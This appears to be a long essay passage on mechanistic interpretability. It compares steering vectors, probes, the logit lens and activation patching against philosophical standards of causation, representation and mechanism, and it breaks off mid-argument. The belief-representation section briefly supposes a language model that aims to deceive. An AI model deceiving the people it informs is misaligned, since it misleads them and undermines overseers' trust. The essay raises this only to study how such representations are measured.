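# Intervention Success and Readable Content as Standards of Evidence in Interpretability

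## The question and the tools behind it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets a network's billions of numbers, and nobody writes down what they are for. Researchers therefore study the network's internal activity while it runs. Some try to read that activity, for instance by training a classifier to recover a fact from it. Others change the activity and observe the effect on the output. We would naturally expect the two approaches to agree. For example, if a pattern of activity makes a model name Paris, it should contain something about Paris, or at least about capitals.

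Intervention success and readable content sometimes support different conclusions. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested the open language model Llama-3.1-8B. Given a country and no worked examples, the model named the capital 8 percent of the time. When Nadaf added one vector to the model's activations at the fourth layer, it named the capital 88 percent of the time with the best of eight prompt wordings, and 66.5 percent on average across all eight. Nadaf then used the model's own output step to turn such vectors into words. The vector that makes the model produce past tenses came out as fragments like "deo", "aber" and "aday". Across the vectors taken from this model, only about 0.4 percent of the fifty top-ranked entries matched a correct answer to the task.

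A researcher can have a vector that controls a behavior and still be unable to find any readable content in it. What that researcher has understood depends on what the tools measure and what we count as understanding.

### Inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers; Llama-3.1-8B has 32. At each token position the model keeps a running list of numbers, 4,096 of them in this case, called the residual stream. Every layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back. Part of the layer, attention, moves information between token positions, and another part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the information at a single position. If h is the stream before a layer, the stream after it is

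h + Attn(h) + MLP(h + Attn(h)),

leaving aside some rescaling. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, draw out what follows when one stacks these additions: at any depth, the stream equals the encoded input plus everything the layers have written so far. A researcher who adds a vector by hand is putting one more term into that sum.

An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at a given layer and position for a given input. A direction is a vector in the same space, treated as something that might represent a concept or control the model's behavior.

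After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by its unembedding matrix, W. W has one row per token in the vocabulary, so the product is a score for every token. Some directions in the stream may get little or no weight in W. Activity along such a direction can affect the answer only if a later layer converts it into activity that W does weight.

### Four tools

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations. The researcher runs many inputs through the model, records the activation h for each, labels each input with some property (positive or negative sentiment, say), and fits a matrix A and an offset b so that

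ŷ = g(Ah + b)

predicts the label. For classification, g is a function that turns scores into probabilities. High accuracy on new inputs means that the property is recoverable from the activation. It does not show that the model uses the property, since, as Barez and colleagues point out, later layers may never touch it. A probe also needs someone to think of the property first and to supply inputs in which it varies.

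The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output matrix too early, to an activation from a middle layer:

scores = Wh.

The result is a ranked list of tokens, roughly what the model would predict if the computation stopped there. Take the sequence A B C A B, which a model should continue with C. In a twelve-layer model, C might first appear in the lens's top twenty at layer 6 and rank first by the end. The lens assumes that a middle layer stores information in the format the output matrix expects, which may not be true.

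Steering changes the activation by adding a vector v at strength α:

h′ = h + αv, where v = mean(h with the behavior) − mean(h without it).

Nadaf built the capitals vector from fifteen prompts, each with five worked examples (a country, then its capital), and the same fifteen inputs without examples. The vector is the difference between the two sets' average activations at the last token. Nadaf then tried strengths from 0.5 to 5 and reported the best. Vectors that make a model perform a task without the examples are called function vectors, a term from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, by Todd, Li and colleagues (2023). They chose the components of their vectors more selectively. They first measured which attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention part) did most to restore the right answer when the worked examples were scrambled, then summed the average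 outputs of those heads, ten of them in GPT-J.

Activation patching replaces instead of adding. The researcher runs the model on a source input and on a target input, copies the activation at some place i from the source run into the target run,

h(target, i) ← h(source, i),

and lets the target run continue. If the output moves toward the source's output, the activation at i has a causal influence on it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this with an image model that they had trained to count objects. One image held objects A and B, the other only A. They copied the middle-layer activation at A's location from the two-object run into the one-object run, and the count went from 1 to 2. Object A is in both images, so its activation must have been carrying something about the rest of the picture. Yet probes recovered the count from these middle-layer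 activations only poorly. At the last layers probes recovered it with over 90 percent accuracy, and there patching the object had stopped mattering.

### Three standards

These tools suit different ideas of what it takes to understand something inside a model.

- **Intervention standard:** a researcher establishes a claim about a model's internals by changing the internals and getting the predicted change in behavior.
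- **Decodability standard:** a researcher understands an internal state when they can read its content out of it.
- **Completeness standard:** a researcher understands a behavior when they know the parts that produce it, what those parts do and how they are organized.

The vocabulary draws heavily on the philosophy of science. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a mechanism, in that field, is a set of entities and activities organized to produce a phenomenon. They also distinguish the vehicle of a representation (the internal state that plays the causal role) from its content (what the state is about). A steering vector is a candidate vehicle, but it is harder to establish whether it has content and what kind.

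### A model small enough to know completely

It helps to have a case in which nothing is hidden. Suppose that the state of a network at some middle layer is just two numbers, (a, s). A later layer computes

y = a if s is at most 0,
y = −a if s is above 0,

and leaves y where a used to be. The output matrix gives the word "hot" the score y and the word "cold" the score −y. It puts zero weight on s. Positive y therefore means "hot" and negative y means "cold".

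In the state (2, −1), s is negative, so y = 2 and the model outputs "hot". Adding the vector (0, 2) changes the state to (2, 1), where s is positive, so y = −2 and the model outputs "cold".

The usual method, taking a difference of means, would find this vector. Suppose one set of prompts asks for the opposite of a word and has s = 1 throughout, another set does not and has s = −1 throughout, and a has the same average in both sets. The difference of means is then exactly (0, 2). Steering a prompt from the second set with strength α changes s to −1 + 2α. The answer flips once α passes one half, and increasing α further changes nothing, so α = 5 gives the same y = −2 as α = 1.

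Next, we can try to read the vector (0, 2) by multiplying it by the output matrix. This gives both "hot" and "cold" a score of 0, so the vector does not project to any word.

A gradient-based readout, which scores a direction by how much a tiny nudge along it changes the output, does no better. The derivative of y with respect to s is zero everywhere except at s = 0, where y jumps and has no derivative. Real networks seldom contain perfect jumps, but a steep smooth curve behaves almost the same way. If the rule is instead y = −a·tanh(5s), y runs from nearly a to nearly −a as s goes from −1 to 1. At (2, −1) the derivative with respect to s is about −0.0018, so the gradient gives a predicted drop in y of about 0.004 when 2 is added to s, while the actual drop is about 4.

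A probe can give different results on the same network, depending on the data. If s equals −1 in every input the researcher collects, the probe has no variation to learn from and finds nothing. If s varies and the researcher thinks to use the label "this prompt requests the opposite", a probe that checks the sign of s is perfectly accurate.

Anyone who knows the rule can see that s is a negation switch. It has no word of its own because it works by changing what the model does with a. The vector (−4, 0) also turns the first answer from "hot" to "cold", but the output matrix correctly translates it as a strong push toward "cold".

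| State | Vector added | New state | Output matrix applied to the new state | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | none | (2, −1) | hot | hot |
| (2, −1) | (0, 2) | (2, 1) | hot | cold |
| (2, −1) | (−4, 0) | (−2, −1) | cold | cold |
| (−2, −1) | none | (−2, −1) | cold | cold |
| (−2, −1) | (0, 2) | (−2, 1) | cold | hot |
| (−2, −1) | (−4, 0) | (−6, −1) | cold | cold |

A researcher who tested only inputs that begin as "hot" would see both vectors produce "cold" and could easily give them the same name. On inputs that begin as "cold", (0, 2) reverses the answer and (−4, 0) leaves it unchanged, so testing those inputs too would reveal the difference without a decoder.

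Patching gives a similar result. A source run in the state (−3, 1) gives y = 3 and "hot", and the target run in (2, −1) also gives "hot". Copying only s from source to target puts the target in (2, 1), where it answers "cold", which neither run did by itself. The value of s therefore matters to the output, but the patch transferred an operation, and a researcher who looked only for the source's answer to reappear would have missed it.

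### Three meanings of "decodes to nothing"

Someone who reports that a steering vector works but decodes to nothing may mean any of three things, and the two-number model shows how much these differ.

They may mean that the vector itself projects to no words, so multiplying v by the output matrix ranks no sensible token at the top. This is true of (0, 2) but not of (−4, 0), and in real models it varies by task. Todd and colleagues found that the capitals vector in GPT-J decoded legibly, with " Moscow", " Bangkok" and " Paris" among its top tokens. The vector for translating English into French decoded to no sensible words, yet it still raised the model to 44.7 percent on words given without examples. An empty projection means that v does not act directly on the scores of the right words, but v may still change what later layers compute, as s does.

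A different claim is that nobody can read the answer from the unsteered state, meaning h before anything is added. In the two-number model, the logit lens on (2, −1) gives "hot", whereas the steered model answers "cold". But the steered answer is always the reverse of the sign of a, so a probe trained on the steered answers would read it from the unsteered state without error. For capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, Nadaf found the right token among the lens's top ten in at most 5.6 percent of cases at any layer, although a small nonlinear probe recovered some of the capitals. The low lens score is not very surprising, because the unsteered model names the capital only 8 percent of the time and the lens at the last layer is the model's own prediction.

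Finally, a paper may report that no one can read the answer from the steered state, either where the vector is added or at any later layer. This is the most puzzling case, because the model is now on its way to the right answer. In the two-number model, the lens on (2, 1) gives "hot" just before the network answers "cold", and it stays wrong until the switch has acted. A linear probe cannot fully fix this if the data include both signs of s, because no straight line separates the "hot" states from the "cold" ones, but a probe that can multiply a by s can separate them.

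For the capitals, Nadaf's lens result after steering was at most 7.8 percent. The steering score counts a capital anywhere in up to five generated tokens, while the lens checks for the capital's first token at one position. If the steered model writes another token before the capital, the result counts as a success for steering but a failure for the lens, even at the last layer. This mismatch could explain some of the gap between the 88 percent steering score and the 7.8 percent lens result, but the two numbers alone are not enough to tell how much.

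## Control, content and mechanism in the philosophy of science

Better scoring might narrow the gap between the steering and lens results for capitals, but it would not settle what either result is evidence for. Philosophers of science have argued about versions of this problem for decades, mostly using barometers, brains and cells as examples. They have written about each of the three standards, and each has a well-known weakness.

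### Causes as handles

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward treats causes as means of controlling their effects. On this view, called interventionism, X causes Y if some change to X, made in the right way, would change Y.

Much depends on what "in the right way" means. Suppose an experimenter gives patients a useless drug, and they recover faster because receiving treatment encourages them. The experimenter changed both whether they took the drug and how fast they recovered, but the drug didn't cause the faster recovery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses this case to motivate four conditions that Woodward developed with Christopher Hitchcock. Let I be the procedure that changes X, and Y the outcome of interest.

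1. I alone sets X, cutting it off from whatever normally determines it.
2. I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from those on the path from I through X to Y.

The drug trial breaks the second condition, because handing over the pill affects recovery without the help of the drug.

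Overwriting an activation, as in patching, satisfies the first condition. Steering doesn't fully satisfy it, because h + αv still depends on whatever produced h. We can fix this by treating the strength α as the variable, but α is zero in every ordinary run of the model. The experiment then shows what happens when someone steers the model, and we would need a further argument to infer how the model does the task without steering.

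The best argument for insisting on interventions is that observation can leave the causal structure open. A falling barometer predicts a storm because low air pressure produces both, and forcing the needle down will not bring on rain. The encyclopedia entry also has an algebraic version, which is easier to follow with numbers filled in. Let X be some activity at an early layer of a network, Y some activity at a middle layer and Z the output, with U and V as outside influences:

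Y = 3X + U
Z = X + 2Y + V.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = 7X + W, where W = 2U + V. A second network could have the same equation for Y but compute Z directly as 7X + W, without using Y. The two networks would produce identical values of X, Y and Z on every input, so a probe on Y would predict Z equally well in both. But if a researcher intervened to raise Y by one unit, Z would rise by two in the first network and would not change in the second.

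Critics have long complained that this account of causation is circular, since all four conditions use causal vocabulary. Interventionists mostly accept that they cannot reduce causation to something else, but they reply that a researcher can check the conditions without already knowing whether X causes Y, which the experiment is meant to find out. This seems right, and the conditions are unusually easy to check in neural networks, because the researcher knows exactly which numbers the edit changed.

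### What one successful push leaves open

Showing that X causes Y only begins to explain Y. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, argues that explaining an outcome means showing how it depends on the conditions behind it, so that we can answer "what if things had been different?" questions. The generalization we rely on must be invariant, meaning it still holds when someone intervenes on those conditions. Invariance comes in degrees, since a generalization may hold under some interventions and fail under others.

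The two-number network shows how little a single push provides. Adding (0, 2) to the state (2, −1) changes the answer from "hot" to "cold". This tells us what the network would have answered if s had been 1 instead of −1, with a equal to 2. At least three generalizations fit the result:

- Adding (0, 2) makes the answer "cold". This fails whenever a is negative.
- Adding (0, 2) reverses the answer. This holds for either sign of a, but only if s starts above −2 and no higher than 0. From −3 the push falls short of the threshold, and from 1 the switch is already on.
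- The output is a when s is at most 0 and −a otherwise. This holds in every state, and it predicts where the other two fail.

Causal effects also depend on background conditions. On Woodward's approach, the effect of moving s from −1 to 1 is the resulting difference in y *in given circumstances*. The effect is −4 when a is 2 and +4 when a is −2. A researcher who averaged over equal numbers of these cases would report an effect of zero, even though changing s reverses the answer in every case.

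Nadaf's capitals experiment covers many countries, eight wordings and a range of strengths, but every test is a close variation on adding a vector to one kind of prompt. We can't tell from the 88 percent what the vector would do to a prompt about rivers, or which later computation its effect depends on.

Woodward later added ways of grading causal relationships that pass the basic test, and *Causation in Biology* (Woodward, 2009) discusses three: stability (whether the relationship survives changes in background conditions), proportionality and specificity.

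Proportionality is about describing a cause at the right level of detail. In an example from *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, someone hangs a 32-pound picture on a hook that can hold 20 pounds, and the picture falls. Saying it fell because it weighed 32 pounds is misleading, because it would also have fallen at 25 pounds. Its weighing more than 20 pounds is a better candidate for the cause. In the two-number network, "steering at strength 5 flipped the answer" is misleading in the same way, since any strength above one half flips it.

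Specificity is how finely a cause controls its effect. A radio's power switch only turns the sound on or off, while its tuning dial selects among many stations, so the dial is the more specific cause of what we hear. In *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, Calcott (2017) connects specificity to biologists' distinction between instructive causes, which shape the result, and permissive causes, which merely allow a process to happen. Biologists call a protein permissive, for example, when its presence sets off the formation of an entire body part.

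The capitals vector looks like a power switch with respect to which capital the model names, and possibly like a dial with respect to which task it performs. The same vector produces Paris from a prompt about France and Cairo from a prompt about Egypt, so the country in the prompt selects the capital. But the vector could control the choice of task quite specifically, if different vectors reliably produce past tenses or translations. When we call a direction a precise control, we should therefore be clear about which effect we mean.

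These refinements are partly meant to answer the most serious objection to interventionism as a theory of explanation. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that the theory puts too few limits on which variables may appear in an explanation. As a result, it either cannot favor a high-level explanation over a low-level one, or it favors explanations so abstract that they are nearly empty. For example, suppose we explain an answer of "cold" with the variable "the state was one of those that lead to 'cold'". This variable is as proportional and invariant as possible, but it explains nothing. Naming a steering vector after its effect carries a similar risk. If "the capitals direction" just means whatever direction makes the model produce capitals, the name adds no information to the experiment.

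### Information that the system uses

The decodability standard instead starts from the idea that some internal states are *about* something. Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) gives an influential account of how this is possible. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms, so its curve carries information about temperature. An engineer wired the strip to the furnace because of this correlation, which gives the strip the function of indicating temperature. In an animal, learning can put an internal state in control of a movement *because* the state tracks some condition. For Dretske, the state's meaning then belongs to the animal rather than to a designer.

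Nicholas Shea defends a more recent theory of the same family, in which a representation has an exploitable relation to the world, such as a correlation or a map-like correspondence, and takes part in internal processes that serve a task. Natural selection and learning help explain why systems have such states. It is unclear how this explanation applies to function vectors, because their tasks come from a few worked examples in a prompt, and training may never have targeted those tasks individually.

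Both accounts combine information with use. A decoder by itself tests only for information, a limitation neuroscientists encountered years before interpretability researchers did. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) argues against the "decoder's dictum", the principle that if we can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, we have strong evidence that the pattern represents it. The paper first reconstructs the best case for the dictum. If groups of neurons carry a code, something in the brain must be able to decode it. A linear classifier takes a weighted sum of activity, which is roughly what one downstream neuron could do. So if a linear classifier can extract some information, the brain should be able to use it too.

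They answer that linear classifiers are "greedy", meaning that they exploit any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. One study used brain scans to classify the direction of visual motion, with 86 percent accuracy from V1, an early visual area, and 65 percent from V5/MT+. Yet V5/MT+ specializes in motion. Most of its cells encode direction, while under half of V1's cells are sensitive to motion at all. Ranking the two areas by decoding accuracy would wrongly suggest that V1 is the more specialized for motion.

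Failure to decode can also mislead. In macaque monkeys, single-neuron recordings show that certain face-processing areas strongly represent the identity of a face, but researchers could not decode identity from scans of the same areas. Even when decoding succeeds, the decoder may use a different format from the one in which the information is stored. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation in which researchers decoded numbers stored in binary by using features of their decimal form.

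Only some of these problems carry over to language models. Part of the trouble in neuroscience comes from imprecise measurement, since one scanner reading pools the activity of a great many neurons. Interpretability researchers can record every activation exactly, so that problem mostly disappears. But a probe can still rely on differences in the activations that the model doesn't use, and complete data may make this worse because it contains more such differences.

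A correlation between a decoder's output and behavior is also not enough to show that the brain uses the decoded information. Ritchie and colleagues discuss a shape-recognition study in which an object's category could be decoded from two visual regions, but the information was stronger on correct trials in only one of them. This is some evidence that the brain uses the information in that region, but the region could instead carry a by-product that correlates with the information in use. They see more promise in connecting the structure of neural activity to a psychological model of behavior. For example, people respond faster to objects whose activity patterns lie further from a classifier's decision boundary, as a standard model of perceptual decisions predicts. They regard this as a lead worth pursuing, but not as proof that the brain uses the information.

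### Criteria for representation in language models

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns the philosophical requirements into tests for neural networks. A pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
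- **Misrepresentation:** an activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

The first criterion has a precise form. If Z is the property and h the activation, the information that one carries about the other is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is our uncertainty about Z before we look at h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Suppose half of all prompts ask for the opposite of a word. Before looking, our uncertainty about whether a given prompt does so is 1 bit. The average loss of a probe (a measure of how badly its stated probabilities fit the truth) can never be lower than the uncertainty that remains. A probe with a loss of 0.3 bits on new prompts would therefore show that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about the property. But a probe with a loss of 1 bit would show nothing either way, since a better probe might still succeed. The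 bound runs in only one direction, which is why a failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one.

Testing for use is harder, because no one knows how the later layers extract the information. Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. The researcher gathers successful probes that could plausibly play this role, preferably small and linear ones, and edits the activation until all their predictions about the property become less certain. For example, if a probe gave a word a 95 percent chance of being a noun and a 5 percent chance of being a verb, an edit that changes these to 50–50 raises the uncertainty from about 0.29 bits to 1 bit. The edit should leave the predictions of probes for *other* properties unchanged. If the model then does its task worse, it was using the information.

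Harding's test is sensible, but it requires a successful probe, so researchers cannot apply it to a direction that controls behavior but that nobody can decode. They cannot use it to show either that the model uses the direction's content or that the direction has none.

The third criterion is meant to explain mistakes. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. BERT may have mistaken "waltzes" for a verb, but that explanation only makes sense if the model has a state that can misrepresent a word's part of speech.

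Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that the possibility of error does not belong among the criteria, because success and failure depend on how a system uses a representation as well as on its accuracy. A driver who stays on the highways will do as well with a map of Toronto that gets only the highways right as with a perfect map, while a driver who holds a perfect map upside down will reliably get lost.

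The examples do show that accuracy and success do not always go together, but Harding allows for this, saying only that misrepresentation will *typically* make performance worse. The faulty map also misrepresents the side streets, so it meets the criterion it is supposed to discredit. The objection is stronger against the idea that correct representation alone explains success than against the requirement that a representation be capable of error.

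Yetman proposes four conditions that are jointly sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so makes possible robust behavior related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behavior. Together, the conditions are meant to avoid triviality. Machine learning researchers often call any intermediate activation a representation, which the philosopher William Ramsey has mocked as the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind".

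Yetman's account of exploitation is especially useful for thinking about steering. Someone can use a map to find a street or to soak up spilled milk. Both uses have effects, but only the first depends on what the map depicts. If an activation encodes parts of speech, damaging it should make the model worse at telling nouns from verbs. If the damage only makes the model confuse dogs with horses, the activation has a causal role, but not the one expected of an encoding of parts of speech.

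Beliefs raise the bar further. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for a state that represents whether sentences are true, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the decoded beliefs are mostly correct on questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** they fit together logically and survive rephrasing.
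- **Uniformity:** the same decoding method works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on them, in the way one relies on beliefs, to work out what to produce.

An earlier failure shows why accuracy alone is not enough evidence. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes that distinguished true statements from false ones with high accuracy on their data. But the data contained sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" and no negated ones like "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, about what guessing would give. The probes had found something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but was not truth.

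Use is the hardest of the four to check. If a researcher changes the representation of "people" from plural to singular, a model that uses it should start to prefer "is" over "are" as the next word. There is no such simple prediction for beliefs. True beliefs would help a model that aims to deceive as much as one that aims to inform, so the effect of changing a belief depends on goals we may not know.

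Uniformity differs from the other criteria because it depends partly on researchers' abilities. Herrmann and Levinstein want a representation that helps researchers interpret the model, so they would not count a state that played the role of belief but that we could not easily interpret or measure. They accept that researchers with better tools could find uniformity where they find none today. On this approach, whether a model has a belief-like representation depends to some extent on the decoders available. That is reasonable for a project about measurement, but it would be strange to say that whether the model itself uses some piece of information depends on our decoders.

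### Parts, activities and organization

The completeness standard comes from philosophers who study how biologists explain things. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), by Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, introduced the definition of a mechanism as entities and activities that run regularly from some set-up to some end state. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, the first releases chemicals that cross a gap and bind to receptors on the second. A good explanation shows how each stage leads to the next, and an account with gaps is only a *sketch* of a mechanism.

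Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) warns that words such as "encode", "process" and "represent", all common in interpretability papers, can hide gaps in an explanation. They may sound like descriptions of what a part does when they only mark where a description should go.

The strongest argument for requiring an explanation to describe the mechanism comes from Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's work on the squid's giant nerve fiber. In 1952, they published equations that predict the shape and speed of the electrical pulse that travels along the fiber, and what would happen at other voltages. Hodgkin and Huxley chose the form of the terms for how easily sodium and potassium cross the cell membrane to fit their measurements. They didn't know what in the membrane let the ions through, and biologists identified the channels responsible only later. Craver argues that the equations alone did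 not explain why the membrane's permeability changes as it does. Researchers could manipulate the system and predict the result very precisely while still lacking an important part of the explanation.

A living brain contains blood vessels and many cells that have nothing to do with a given behavior, so we need a criterion for which parts belong to the behavior's mechanism. Craver's criterion is mutual manipulability. A component belongs to the mechanism for a behavior if it is part of the system, some intervention on the component would change the behavior, and some intervention on the behavior would change the component. For example, damaging a rat's hippocampus makes the rat worse at navigating a maze, and having the rat navigate a maze changes activity in its hippocampus. The two-way test helps exclude background conditions. Stopping someone's heart would stop them from doing a crossword,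 but starting a crossword barely affects the heart.

In a neural network, the second half of the test is too easy to pass, because almost any change to the prompt slightly alters almost every activation. To make it informative, a researcher needs a comparison, such as whether a component responds much more strongly to a prompt with the task than to a similar prompt without it.

Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter raise a deeper problem in *Constitutive Relevance, Mutual Manipulability, and Fat-Handedness* (2016). The activity of the rat's neurons is part of its navigating, not a cause of it. Changing the navigating therefore directly changes some of the neurons, and changing the relevant neurons directly changes the navigating. Such interventions are unavoidably "fat-handed", meaning that they change the whole and its parts at once. But Woodward's second condition forbids an intervention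 on one variable from affecting the other by a separate route, so Craver cannot simply use Woodward's definition to say what makes something a component.

Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich accept much of this in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021). They reinterpret top-down experiments, such as putting a rat in a maze, as interventions on the mechanism's *input* followed by observation of what happens inside. A component is then whatever lies causally between the mechanism's input and its output, and ordinary interventions can test for that. This version suits neural networks well, because a researcher can change the prompt and watch a component respond, then change the component and watch the answer, without having to intervene on "the behavior" as such.

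### How much detail is enough

A natural objection to the completeness standard is that it favors explanations with unnecessary detail. Arnon Levy and William Bechtel argue in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* (2013) that an explanation can work because it leaves details out. For example, certain small gene circuits respond only to signals that last a while. Their pattern of connections explains this, and circuits made of different molecules can share that pattern. Listing the molecules would make it harder to see what the circuits have in common.

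Craver and David Kaplan reply in *Are More Details Better?* (2020) that mechanists want more *relevant* details and never wanted every detail. Relevance depends on the contrast we are trying to explain, and a complete account contains only the details relevant to that contrast, and all of them. Suppose we want to know why a model answered "cold" and not "hot". In the two-number network, the signs of a and s are relevant to that contrast. The exact size of a is not, although it would be if we wanted to know why y was −2 and not −3.

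This seems a good answer to the charge of clutter, and it means that a complete explanation can be short. But whether an explanation is complete then depends on which contrast is chosen. An account that is complete for "why a capital and not some other word?" may be only part of the explanation for "why Canberra and not Sydney?" Researchers also can't use this answer to work out in advance which of a model's billions of numbers are relevant. They have to find out by experiment, or by proposing a simpler algorithm and checking it against the network, as in causal abstraction, a formal theory of when a network implements an algorithm.

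### Where the standards conflict

These theories of content give little support to the simplest version of the decodability standard, on which we understand a state once we can read something from it. Dretske and Shea require that the system use what can be read from the state. Harding, Yetman, and Herrmann and Levinstein require this too, and they test for it by intervening. A probe with 99 percent accuracy on a property that the model does not use would satisfy none of these theories. To this extent, they already include a version of the intervention standard. They also require that the effects of an intervention match the content, as the effects of using a map match its content when someone finds a street with it but not when someone mops up milk with it.

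Interventionism, by contrast, does not require a cause to have content. The moon's gravity causes the tides without representing anything. Interventionists also count omissions as causes. If a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, they say the failure caused the death, because watering would have saved it. They also count removing an obstacle as a cause. If a steering vector works by disabling a component that had been suppressing the right answer, they would therefore count the vector as a cause of the answer, even though there would be no reason to expect the answer, or even the task, to be readable in it.

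Mechanists often rely on interventions, and Craver needs them to tell a mechanism's components from parts that play no role in it. But mechanists treat a successful intervention as evidence about the mechanism, whereas Woodward regards the pattern of dependence that interventions reveal as explanatory in itself. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, for example, can be used to answer a wide range of "what if?" questions, so an interventionist has reason to call them explanatory, while Craver objects that they leave out the ion channels. In practice the two sides may often want the same experiments. Woodward (2021) argues in *Causation and Mechanisms in Biology* that biological information about what makes a difference often corresponds to information about how things connect in space and time. A researcher who keeps asking "what if?" about smaller and smaller parts will end up with something close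 to a mechanism, unlike one who stops at a single vector and a single behavior.

Versions of the decodability standard also differ on who must be able to decode the representation. For Harding, a probe stands in for the model's later layers, and what matters is whether those layers can extract the information. Herrmann and Levinstein also require the representation to be useful to researchers. The capitals vector shows how these requirements can differ. The later layers of Llama-3.1-8B respond to it in an orderly way, producing different capitals for different countries, so they may well be extracting something from it. That could be a description of the task or directive content, which is more like a command. The vector may also have no content and just happen to trigger the right process. The steering score is compatible with all three possibilities.

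## What probes and verbal readouts show

Harding's test for use uses a probe in place of a model's later layers, which makes sense only if the probe finds something that the activation already holds in a convenient form. But a probe is a trained classifier, so with enough capacity and labeled examples, it might learn the researcher's task by itself and use the activations only to identify the word. Researchers argued about this mainly between 2019 and 2021, using ELMo and BERT, the language models of the time. Their arguments apply to any decoder, including newer ones that answer in full sentences.

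### Did the probe find it or learn it?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict the part of speech of each word from ELMo's activations, choosing among 45 tags. To see how much of the score came from the probes themselves, they also trained each kind of probe on a *control task*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo has no reason to represent these tags, so a probe should get them right only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

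selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags.

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger probe memorizes so well that its accuracy is weak evidence about how ELMo organizes grammar. When Hewitt and Liang shrank its hidden layer to ten units, it lost only 0.1 points of accuracy and its selectivity rose to 16.6.

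Selectivity can also change which layer appears to represent parts of speech better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2 against 96.6 percent, but selectivity was higher on the second layer, 31.4 against 26.0. One explanation is that probes can identify the word itself more easily from the first layer, and most words have one usual tag.

Hewitt and Liang's method assumes that a good score on random tags must come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a result that casts doubt on this assumption. The language model itself, prompted to name the tag, scored 74.48 percent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, prompting was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The activations probably make each word easy to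 identify, which helps with any task defined word by word, even a random one.

Selectivity is therefore a comparison with one particular shortcut, and the researcher has to choose the right one. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To control for this, the study shuffles the success labels among activations from the same position. It scores probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing. In Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes' AUROC was on average 0.284 higher than that of the shuffled-label controls, so they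 were detecting more than position.

### Information that a limited decoder can use

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction between a probe finding a property in the activations and learning it. If a probe is meant to measure how much information the activations carry about the property, the best probe is the most accurate one, because its loss gives the tightest bound on that information. They argued that it makes no sense to prefer a weak probe or to penalize memorization, which is a large part of knowing a language.

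They then proved that the amount of information, measured this way, says nothing about the model. Let S be a sentence and T the part of speech of one of its words. Assume that BERT never gives two different sentences the same activations, which is very likely, since the activations are long lists of real numbers. Then someone could in principle work back from the activations to the sentence. Processing a signal can never add information about something else, a result called the data-processing inequality. Applying it twice gives

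I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S).

The two ends are equal, so the middle term equals them. BERT's activations therefore hold exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does. The same would be true of a network with random weights, provided it produced different activations for different sentences.

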